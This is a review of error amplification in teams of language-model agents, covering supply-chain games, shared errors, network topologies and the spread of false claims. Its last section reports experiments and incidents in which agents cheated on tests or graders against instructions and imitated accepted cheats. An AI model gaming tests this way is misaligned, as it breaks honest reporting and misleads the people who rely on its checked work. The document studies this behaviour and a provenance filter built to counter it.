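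Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

Here D is the whole sequence of customer demand. The first term measures how much an agent's average order changes from one demand sequence to another. The second measures how much its orders vary when the sequence stays the same. Suppose a factory orders 12 cases on average in games with high demand and 8 in games with low demand, and the two types of game are equally common. The demand-driven variance is 4. If its orders have a standard deviation of 3 within each type of game, the decision-driven variance is 9, and the total is 13.

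Demand was identical in all 30 runs, so all the variation between runs came from the agents' decisions. In another experiment, customers bought 4 cases every week, so the agents had no change in demand to react to. Their orders still varied between runs, with more variation closer to the factory and later in the game.

To explain this growth, Long and colleagues analyse a simplified supply chain. Each agent updates its forecast by giving a weight λ to the latest order and 1 − λ to the old forecast. Its stock target is θ times the forecast plus a random decision error, and its order is the target minus its inventory position. The inventory position is the beer in stock plus the beer on order, minus the beer owed to customers. It changes by a simple rule:

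new position = old position + own order − order received

Deliveries do not appear in this rule because a delivered case moves from "on order" to "in stock" and leaves the total unchanged. An agent that follows the rule therefore does not react to a late delivery. An agent that looks only at the stock it has on hand orders more when a delivery is late, and its supplier then receives a surge in orders that customer demand did not cause.

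In this model, each hop multiplies the demand-driven variance by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

This is the formula that Chen and colleagues derived for exponential smoothing, with θ in place of L and λ as the smoothing weight. If every agent's decision error has variance σ², the decision-driven variance at agent k is at least

2σ²·(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)

The factor of 2 arises because the supplier sees two deviations for each ordering error. An agent that orders one case too many this week orders one too few the next, because the extra case then counts towards its inventory position.

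With θ = 4, for a delivery time of three weeks plus the week between orders, and λ = 0.2, Γ is 3.3. If customer demand and the agents' decision errors both have a variance of 1, the factory's demand-driven variance is at least 120 and its decision-driven variance at least 103. Very smooth forecasts, with λ = 0.01, lower these bounds to 1.4 and 9. Smoothing nearly removes the amplification of demand, but each agent still adds its own errors. When Γ is close to 1, these errors accumulate rather than amplify, raising the decision-driven variance by about 2σ² per agent.

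Long and colleagues also prove that, when demand is fixed, the variance of any agent's orders in this model never falls from one week to the next. But with constant settings the variance approaches a finite level, so a rise over time does not mean that a chain of four agents is unstable.

The model allows negative orders, although real orders stop at zero. It also treats all decision errors as independent, although agents built on the same language model may misjudge a situation in the same way. Long and colleagues prove that small random errors would be enough to cause large swings among agents that follow this ordering rule, but they do not claim that language models follow it.

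### Why majority votes did not help

If the variation came from randomness in how a model picks its words, asking the model several times and taking the most common answer should reduce the variation. Long and colleagues had each agent decide by majority vote over 10 samples, and then over 100. The orders still varied widely between runs, and extreme orders remained. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

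They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy. The agents overreact to unfilled orders and neglect beer already in transit, so drawing more samples repeats the same faulty reasoning.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because an agent that made the same mistake every time would place the same orders in every run. GPT-4o mini came close to this. Its costs varied by only 13 percent of the average, but in the 20-week game the average was 7,093, more than twice that of the student teams. Some randomness must therefore survive the vote. One possibility is that a model is almost evenly divided between two very different orders. If it orders 4 cases in 52 percent of samples and 12 in the other 48, a vote over 100 samples still produces an order of 12 about a third of the time. The supply chain can then enlarge the difference. Long and colleagues make a related point about their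 theorems: unless a vote brings the variance of each decision very close to zero, what remains can still travel up the chain. (Votes do work in some other settings, which a later section covers.)

### Budget limits and shared demand

A spending limit lowered the agents' costs and made their behavior steadier. Each agent received a fixed budget, and a program blocked any order that exceeded the money left, so an agent that had run out of beer could no longer place an enormous order. In a separate test, a central program told all four agents what customers had bought that week. The table gives the change in average cost in the 20-week game.

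| Model | Budget limit | Current customer demand | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −39% | −38% | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | −25% | −18% | −25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −41% | −25% | −49% |
| Qwen | −3% | −7% | −10% |

For GPT-5 mini, sharing demand information added almost nothing once there was a budget. The budget also reduced the variation in Llama's costs from 46 to 37 percent of the average.

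Qwen gained more from a budget in the longer game, where extreme orders have more time to cause damage. Over 25 weeks, the budget lowered Qwen's average cost by 22 percent and its highest cost by 45 percent, and the variation in cost fell from 26 to 12 percent of the average.

Unlike a longer time headway between cars, a budget doesn't change how an agent responds to small disturbances. It only limits the largest orders, so small disturbances can keep growing until they reach the limit. In the 25-week experiment, Long and colleagues set the budget at twice the total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A real company would have to estimate that total. A limit that is too high has little effect, and one that is too low prevents the agents from meeting a real rise in demand.

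A five-week history of demand with an analysis of its volatility lowered GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 percent, but the more advanced models did worse with this information than with the current week's demand alone. Data on other agents' stock and beer in transit helped little and often made order swings larger.

Long and colleagues also reworded the goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of the costs of storage and unfilled orders. This cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44 percent. Among the advanced models, their cost table shows that costs fell by 15 percent for Llama but rose by 22 percent for GPT-5 mini and 70 percent for Qwen, although they describe the effect on these models as negligible.

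### Training the agents on the game

Long and colleagues then trained Qwen with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make decisions with good outcomes more likely. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the current model plays a group of games. Training then reinforces the orders that led to lower costs than the group's average and discourages those that led to higher ones. All four agents used the same model, which learned from the results of all four positions. After training, each agent again saw only its own part of the chain.

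During training, customer demand varied randomly around an average that changed from game to game. The test used the standard jump from 4 to 8 cases. Over 30 runs, the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the highest from 2,847 to 1,353, and the variation in cost from 26 to 13 percent of the average. Even without a budget limit, no agent ordered as many as 100 cases in any week. Adding a limit brought only small further gains.

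The trained model still chose its words at random, so random sampling does not by itself make orders unstable. Training and the budget limit reduced the relative variation by about the same amount, but training lowered the average cost by 40 percent, compared with 22 percent for the budget limit.

Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each position, using only that position's costs. Orders varied slightly less than before training, but extreme orders remained and the average cost was higher than with the untrained model. They conclude that good training needs information about costs in the whole supply chain. Their successful version does not fully support this, because its best reward also scored each order by the later costs of the agent that placed it. The clearer difference is that the successful version trained one model across all four positions. Companies that will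 not share a model may therefore gain little from sharing their cost figures, but the experiment does not test this.

### Stronger reasoning and shared stock data

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran the cleaner test with independent demand. Customers bought between 0 and 8 cases a week, with every number equally likely. If a retailer refilled to a fixed level, its orders would have the same variance as demand, 6.7. They compared two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, with two that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Each configuration played 32 games of 20 weeks, with and without information about the other agents' stock and unfilled orders. The table gives the variance of orders.

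| Model | Average, no sharing | Average, sharing | Median, no sharing | Median, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.4 | 20.2 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4 | 17.7 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 | 40.4 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 11.9 |

Both reasoning and sharing lowered the variance, but no group's median fell to 6.7. Reasoning hardly affected how much the variance grew along the chain. Jiang and colleagues report that order variance increased by 82 percent with DeepSeek-V3, 80 percent with DeepSeek-R1, and 74 percent with both GPT models. The reasoning models seem to have started with smaller swings, not amplified them less. A conventional program that based its stock target on recent demand showed no significant growth in variance.

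Like the people Sterman studied, the agents also gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Ten cases on order will soon arrive, so they should reduce the next order as much as ten cases in stock. Jiang and colleagues estimated both effects from the agents' orders and found that beer on order consistently reduced the next order by less. An agent with this habit keeps ordering during the weeks before its first delivery arrives and then has far too much beer.

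When only the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer used a reasoning model, that agent's own costs fell, but the costs of the whole chain and the variance of orders rose. The stronger agent still saw only distorted orders, and it responded to them in its own interest. Using a reasoning model at the retailer, which sees actual customer demand, brought a moderate improvement. Sharing stock data removed the conflict between an agent's own costs and those of the chain.

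This result may depend on the models. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* that adding a more capable model to a chain of Llama agents can improve both stability and overall performance. They also reported, in an earlier version of the paper, that sharing information among only some of the companies can help about as much as sharing it among all of them.

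The evidence on stock data conflicts. Such data often increased the order swings in experiments by Long and colleagues. The studies used different models and customers, and they measured success differently. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts a 2006 finding by Croson and Donohue that sharing stock data among human players reduced the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it.

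Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, found amplification with all five models they tested. They measure it as the standard deviation of demand at one stage divided by that at the stage below, which is a gain rather than a ratio of variances. For Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the gain was 19.2 in one measurement and 28.6 in another, although this model avoided the usual human biases in a simpler task with one buyer and one order. Information about the other agents lowered the gain for Qwen-2.5 from 13.8 to 4.5 in one measurement and from 23.1 to 10.7 in the other, both still far above 1.

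With the same information, GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, but Zhao and colleagues do not consider this good management. The agent had begun to copy its partners' actions instead of looking for a better policy. A ratio near zero means that orders barely respond to changes in demand, and a company that ignores a lasting rise in sales will run out of stock. Chen and Samroengraja's *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs* shows that steadier orders can be a poor goal even for a well-designed policy. When a factory with limited capacity supplies several shops, a policy that steadies the factory's incoming orders does not necessarily lower the total cost.

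## Parallel agents, coordinators and shared errors

In a simple chain, each step depends on a single agent, which passes any new error directly to the next agent. Developers can instead have several agents work in parallel and combine their answers. A system's topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which others. In a star topology, the agents report to a coordinator, which produces a single result. In a mesh, the agents read and respond to one another's work. Both can remove some of the error that a chain would pass on, but how much they remove depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes.

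### Averaging when errors are shared

Suppose that k agents estimate the same number, each with an error of variance σ², and a program averages their answers. If the errors are independent, the average has an error variance of σ²/k. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r, the variance is

σ²·(r + (1 − r)/k)

Each agent's error then consists of a part that all the agents share, with variance rσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging over k agents divides the variance of the separate parts by k but does not reduce the shared part. With four agents, the variance falls to 0.25σ² at r = 0, which shrinks the typical error by 50 percent, but only to 0.625σ² at r = 0.5, which shrinks it by 21 percent. At r = 0.5, even a thousand agents would leave a variance of about 0.5σ². *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* uses the same formula for right-or-wrong answers,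 with p(1 − p) in place of σ², where p is the chance that an agent is right.

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent agents would do as well as the team:

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Four agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones.

Averaging at every step slows the growth of random errors along a chain but does not stop it. At a gain of 1, the variances of the steps add up. If four agents with independent errors carry out each step and pass on their average, 48 steps produce the same variance as 12 steps of a plain chain. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same variance builds up in about 19 steps. If the gain is below 1, averaging lowers the level at which the error settles.

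### How often language models make the same mistake

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured these correlations. They gave 15 open models 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. Their main results come from 2.51 million answers that the agents gave before seeing one another's.

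Across the questions, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when the answers came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. By the formula above, thirty copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent agents, and thirty different models to about 1.65. Compared with a single agent, teams of thirty copies reduced the average error by a median of only 1.7 percent across the models. If each model's answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. At a correlation of 0.906, a chain with four agents at every step would reach at about step 13 the error that a single-agent chain reaches at step 12.

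The copies did not influence one another's answers to a given question. But each model had its own bias on each question, and taking more samples only measures that bias more precisely. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, although this explained only about 17 percent of the shared error. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found too few such mistakes to account for the result.

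Discussion made the answers more alike but not much more accurate. Teams of five agents saw one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds, which cut the spread of answers by 93 percent but left the shared error almost unchanged. For most models, at least three of the five agents gave exactly the same number on at least half of the questions. In a separate set of runs, agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's gained about as much accuracy as those that discussed them. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

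Mixing models helped more. A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than teams of copies of each. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and Fortuna and Bertalanič turned off extended reasoning. Agents that can look things up might share fewer errors.

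Voting can work better than averaging if the wrong answers differ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* points out that the right answer can then win even if fewer than half of the agents find it. If four of ten agents give the correct sum and the other six each give a different wrong one, the correct sum wins the vote.

The opposite happened in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote provides no way to identify which model is right.

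*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of three models that were each right about 82 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 91 percent of the time. In a simple model used by Liu and colleagues, the agents are all right or all wrong together with probability r and are otherwise independent. Under that model, with r = 0.6, a majority vote would be right only about 86 percent of the time.

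Li and Hai (2026) show in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that, in their model, adding agents to a majority vote cannot lower its error rate below a minimum caused by shared errors. They also analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models on whether to approve or reject a case. A simple majority was not the best rule when wrong approvals and wrong rejections were penalised differently. Choosing the required number of votes to suit those penalties lowered the loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale.

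### A chain, a star and a mesh on the same task

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, compared three topologies on a task in which agents had to update a record 12 times by fixed rules. The record contained a number, a letter and a level from 1 to 9. In the chain, one agent made each update. In the star, four agents each proposed an update, and a fifth agent, the judge, decided what to pass on. In the mesh, four agents made proposals, read one another's, revised their own and then voted. All the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and none could see the earlier steps. Each topology had 100 trials.

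The table gives the total distance between the number and its correct value, added up over the 12 steps.

| | Chain | Mesh | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative error | 2,094 | 1,241 | 1,184 |
| Spectral radius | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Model calls per step | 1 | 8 | 5 |

The spectral radius is that of a matrix that adds up all the direct and indirect influences between agents, giving less weight to longer paths. By this measure, the chain should have been the most stable, but it had by far the largest error. Like the eigenvalues discussed earlier, the measure cannot detect growth along a one-way chain, and it leaves out the new errors that agents add at every step.

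Parks and Alharthi attribute the result to the accumulation of these fresh errors. If the fresh errors are random and independent, and agents pass on inherited errors in full, averaging the work of four agents at each step halves the typical error, so the chain's cumulative error should be twice that of the star or the mesh. The actual ratios were 1.77 for the star and 1.69 for the mesh.

The ratios are close to the prediction, but the explanation has several problems. By Parks and Alharthi's own formula for correlated errors, a ratio of 1.77 implies a correlation of about 0.09 between the four agents (they give 0.06), which would be very low for four copies of one small model. The judge also had no instruction to average the proposals. It received the rules and the current record, so it could work out its own answer, discard three wrong proposals and keep the right one. The mesh used a majority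 vote, which can also discard wrong proposals.

The errors also seem too large to come from small random deviations. Under the task's rules, an agent multiplies the number by 1.25 when it is below 70 and by 0.75 otherwise, and then makes smaller adjustments. The correct number therefore settles between about 34 and 116. The chain's error averaged 175 per step, which is more than the width of that range. Unless the trials began with a very high number, some agents must have made large mistakes, for example by continuing to multiply by 1.25 after the number had passed 70.

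The rules can also change the size of an error even when no agent makes a mistake. An inherited error grows by a quarter at some steps and shrinks by a quarter at others, so the cumulative error doesn't measure the agents' contribution alone.

The star also used five times as many model calls as the chain, and the mesh used eight times as many, so some of their advantage may come from the extra computation rather than the topology. A fairer test would let each agent in the chain attempt its step several times. The experiment shows that a second look at each step can reduce accumulated error, but it tested only one model on one task with three topologies, so it does not show which way of combining answers works best.

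### What the 17-fold figure measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reported that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, while teams with a coordinator amplify them 4.4-fold. Neither figure measures how much errors grow along a chain or how much the number of wrong answers increases.

A 2026 revision of the paper covers 260 configurations, combining five architectures with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Besides a single agent, Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of team, usually with three working agents. In independent teams, a program joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. Centralized teams had a coordinator that divided the task and reviewed the results. In decentralized teams, the agents debated. Hybrid teams had a coordinator and also let the agents talk to one another.

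The 17.2 and 4.4 are "trace-level" factors. Kim and colleagues estimated them from the text the agents produced during each run, as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures. They also define a task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and report values of about 1.1 to 1.3. The third column of the table gives this ratio, calculated from the average success rates.

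| Architecture | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

On average, only the independent teams failed noticeably more often than a single agent. Their failure rate could not have been 17 times as high, because single agents failed on 53.4 percent of the tasks, and even a team that failed on every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often. The agents in these teams never saw one another's work, so errors did not pass between them.

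The trace-level factor also did little to explain which systems succeeded. In a regression on all 260 configurations, its effect on success was not significant (p = 0.658), and neither was its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022) only before correction for the number of effects tested. Kim and colleagues gave each architecture one factor for all six sets of tasks, so the regression has little power to separate error amplification from other differences between the architectures.

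The type of task mattered much more. On financial research, centralized teams solved 63.1 percent of the tasks and single agents 34.9 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. On PlanCraft, where agents make objects in Minecraft, independent teams solved 17.0 percent and single agents 56.8 percent, a relative loss of 70.0 percent. Even the best kind of team did 39 percent worse than single agents there. On the other four sets of tasks, the changes ranged from −35 to +9 percent.

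Judging from records of individual runs, the results may depend on how easily a task can be split. A financial question can be divided into news, company filings and business operations, which three agents can research at the same time. To make a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. Centralized teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. All the systems had the same budget of reasoning text, so teams had less for each turn.

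Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination brings little benefit once a single agent can solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. They call this their most robust result, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the regression term linking team size to the single agent's success is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same set of tasks.

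### How much a checking hub can help

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a simple limit on how much a parallel team can raise the risk of failure. Suppose that n agents each do a different part of a job, each part contains an error with probability p, and one uncorrected error ruins the whole. As in a chain that repairs no errors, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n·p

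If a single agent doing one part fails with probability p, a team doing n parts has at most n times that risk. If a central hub catches and corrects each error with probability d, the risk for each part falls to p(1 − d), and the team's risk is at most n(1 − d) times the single agent's original risk.

In Banu's example, three agents write parts of a software update and each has an error rate of 10 percent. Without a check, the update fails 27.1 percent of the time, 2.71 times the single-agent rate. A reviewer that catches half of the errors lowers this to 14.3 percent, or 1.43 times the single-agent rate.

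The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent and equally likely, and that the hub is equally good at catching all of them and makes no mistakes of its own. Banu warns against treating Kim and colleagues' figures of 17.2 and 4.4 as measurements of these quantities. Under this model, the factor can be at most 3 in a team of three agents.

The assumption about the hub's own mistakes matters most. Let the hub spoil a result with probability h, for example by combining two correct parts wrongly. The chance of failure becomes

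1 − (1 − h)·(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

In the example, the hub's benefit disappears when h reaches about 15 percent. Such a hub still catches half of the agents' errors, but the update fails as often as it would without a check.

Shared errors have a different effect here than in a vote. If the three agents always made their errors in the same runs, the unchecked update would fail 10 percent of the time instead of 27.1 percent. But a hub that looks for disagreements would miss a mistake that all three agents made in the same way.

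### When the coordinator is wrong

A coordinator can see all the results together. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the rate of errors from omitted context was 8.3 percent in centralized teams and 24.1 percent in independent ones. By the data processing inequality, no other arrangement of the same agents can outperform a coordinator that reads everything and uses it perfectly.

The coordinator's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, limits this advantage. A coordinator that can read 100,000 tokens can handle at most 50 agents if each sends a 2,000-token report. A larger team needs shorter reports or a tree of intermediate coordinators, and each layer of the tree adds a hop where information can be lost.

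Averaging several agents' answers does not reduce the coordinator's own errors. Suppose four agents each add an independent error of variance σ² at every step, and a coordinator averages their answers but adds an error of variance c to the result. Each step then adds σ²/4 + c. A plain chain adds σ² per step, so the star arrangement is better only if c is below 0.75σ². If the coordinator's errors are as large as the other agents', the star does worse than the chain.

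In a star, the coordinator's result also becomes the starting point for every agent at the next step. If a coordinator asks three agents to analyse a company's 2023 accounts when the user wanted the 2024 accounts, all three may do their work correctly and return reports that agree, which makes the mistake look like a confirmed finding. In the REPA tests described earlier, an injected error reduced accuracy far more when every agent saw it than when only one did.

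The judge in Parks and Alharthi's star was in a similar position. It could compare the four proposals with the rules, but it had no copy of the earlier steps, so it could not tell whether the record it received was already wrong. The star had the lowest cumulative error, but when the researchers added 15 to the number in the record, its final number changed the most, by an average of 444, compared with 247 in the mesh and 238 in the chain.

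Chance variation between runs may explain part of these changes. Parks and Alharthi had predicted the order of the three topologies from the condition number of their influence matrix, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. A random guess would order three topologies correctly one time in six.

Kim and colleagues tested weaker coordinators on web research tasks. A centralized team that used GPT-5 for every role was right 34 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 21 percent when the much weaker GPT-5 nano replaced only the coordinator, and to 19 percent when it replaced only the agents under the coordinator. Replacing one coordinator therefore lowered accuracy almost as much as replacing all the agents under it. With Google's models, accuracy fell from 37 percent to 23 percent with a weaker coordinator and to 18 percent with weaker agents under it. With Anthropic's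 models, the weaker coordinator made almost no difference.

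## Errors and cheating that spread by imitation

In the supply chain, orders grew from one agent to the next. An error can also be amplified by spreading to more agents, even if it stays the same size. An agent may repeat another agent's false claim or copy a shortcut that breaks the rules. The team can then reach a false consensus, agreeing on something that contradicts the evidence.

### The adoption threshold

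Suppose that an agent with an error exposes n other agents to it, and that each of them adopts it with probability p. On average, the first agent then persuades

R = n·p

others. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infectious diseases. While few agents have the error, the number of new adopters multiplies by R in each round, so the error tends to spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, put the rule the other way round: an idea can spread exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/p others.

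If each adopter writes to six agents and one in ten of them adopts the error, R, the average number of new adopters per adopter, is 0.6. The first adopter leads to an average of 0.6 new ones, then 0.36, and so on, for an expected total of 2.5 adopters, including the first, in a network of any size. If one in five adopts the error, R is 1.2, and after ten rounds the expected total is 32 and still rising. Even then, the first agent persuades nobody in 26 percent of cases, and the error eventually dies out by chance in about 63 percent.

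In a chain where each agent passes its work to only one other, n is 1, so R cannot exceed 1. The number of adopters can multiply only if agents have several readers.

The chance of adoption can also change from hop to hop. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave one agent an idea and told it to spread the idea. In teams of six, the idea spread much less when that agent could write to only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. Harmful ideas spread less than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions made the agents almost immune. In longer chains, some ideas kept spreading while their content changed, so a steady rate of adoption does not mean the original claim survives. The researchers had selected these ideas for their ability to spread, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents adopt ordinary mistakes.

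### One false claim in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues replace the single number n with a map of who reads whom. In their model, s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds a false claim at step t, and A_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 otherwise. An agent adopts the claim from one adopter it reads with probability β. Leaving out corrections, the model is

s_i(t+1) = s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))·[1 − Π(1 − β·A_ij·s_j(t))]

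The product is the chance that none of the agents it reads persuades it. If agents also drop the claim at a rate δ, the early warning sign is

β·ρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the map. For five agents who all read one another, ρ(A) is 4, and for a coordinator with four workers it is 2. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the claim would at first spread in the mesh and fade in the star.

In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero and the criterion never predicts growth, but a claim can still pass down the chain until every agent holds it. Xie and colleagues observed such spread in six common frameworks for building agent teams. Two were chains, two were stars and two were meshes, each with three or four agents. They put one plausible but outdated claim into the first agent's instructions and counted the agents that relied on it. Every agent adopted it in five of the frameworks, and 89 percent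 did in the sixth, a chain. The claim moved one agent at a time in the chains, reached all the workers at once in the stars, and reached almost every agent within three steps in the meshes.

These teams are too small to show sustained growth, and agents rarely question their own instructions. In most settings, when the false claim arrived in an ordinary message instead, it almost never reached the final result unless its wording made it seem authoritative. β therefore depends heavily on how an agent encounters a claim.

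Adoption also depends on where the claim starts. In both stars, every agent adopted a claim that started with the coordinator. When it started with a worker, the adoption rate was 16 percent in one star and 10 percent in the other. A worker's claim reaches the other workers only if the coordinator repeats it.

### Tracking where claims came from

When several agents repeat a claim, a reader may count them as separate sources even if they all copied it from one source. Xie and colleagues built a filter that records the origin of every claim. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with those it has confirmed. It passes on claims that agree with the confirmed ones and returns contradictory ones, with the evidence, to the agent that wrote them. Depending on the setting, it either labels the remaining claims as unverified or checks them.

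The filter's three settings kept the false claim out of the final result in 89, 93 and 94 percent of runs on average, compared with 32 percent when agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them. The filter used between 21,000 and 58,000 tokens per usable result, while self-review used 13,000. The filter did worse in some cases. In one star network, the setting that used the fewest tokens succeeded in only 58 percent of runs with one kind of false message.

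When the filter kept a record but could not block claims, it protected 3.1 percent of runs, hardly more than the 2.2 percent with no filter. The checks relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a filter without a good reference would probably do worse.

The filter also tests the early warning sign. In one star, it lowered the estimated β from 0.42 to between 0.04 and 0.07, and the share of agents that ended up with the claim fell from 80 percent to between 4 and 18 percent. The claim should still have spread according to the criterion, because β·ρ(A) remained above δ, but the predicted growth was only 7 to 12 percent per step, too slow to matter in a short run. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

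### Cheating after one accepted example

Agents can imitate methods as well as claims. One such method is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on it with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricking the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, so an agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

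When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs that showed whether each one was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating program that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison may exaggerate the effect of imitation. Teammates worked on the same problem, so the agents that saw a cheat may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record, which avoids this difficulty. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

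| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first example has by far the largest effect, so the gain is not constant. For Terra, one cheat adds 41 percentage points and the next two together add only 10. Comparing only zero examples with three would give an average of 17 points per example. If four agents read each cheat, R would be 0.68 based on this average, and the cheating should die out. Using the 41 points that the first example actually adds, R is 1.64, and the cheating should spread.

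Later examples sway fewer agents than they would if each example persuaded independently. One example of cheating roughly halves the share of Terra agents that stay honest, from 83 to 42 percent. If the second and third examples each halved it again, 89 percent of agents would cheat after three examples, but only 68 percent do. Some agents seem hard to persuade however many examples they see.

Imitation can increase cheating even in a simple chain where each agent reads one earlier program. If we put the table's figures for GPT-4.1 (a = 0.09 and b = 0.86) into the right-or-wrong recursion, the share of cheating agents would level off at 39 percent, although only 9 percent cheat without an example.

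### Permission and method

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns a method that works and gets a sign that cheating is allowed. Vaid separated these effects by changing only the label. With a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated anyway. Acceptance therefore increases imitation, but rejecting a cheat while leaving it in view does not prevent imitation.

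Telling agents what will be accepted can encourage them to cheat even when they have no example to imitate. In one experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that programs are accepted if they pass the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked in teams with an empty record and did not read this sentence, 4 cheated.

A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked best before the cheat had been approved. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the record showed it as accepted.

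The habit of cheating mostly stayed within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 against 32 percent.

Cheating has also spread through stored work outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that wrote mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the grader that let its false proofs pass, and the platform automatically added them to a shared library. Other agents found them there while looking for good techniques. The group soon had false solutions to all 34 remaining problems, although only 14 percent of the agents cheated.

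Real incidents rarely show how much of the cheating comes from imitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case where OpenAI agents used a message board to exchange ways to cheat. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so its readers may have been more inclined to cheat than other agents.

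### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, 11 percent of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent cheated three rounds later. Across the experiment, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

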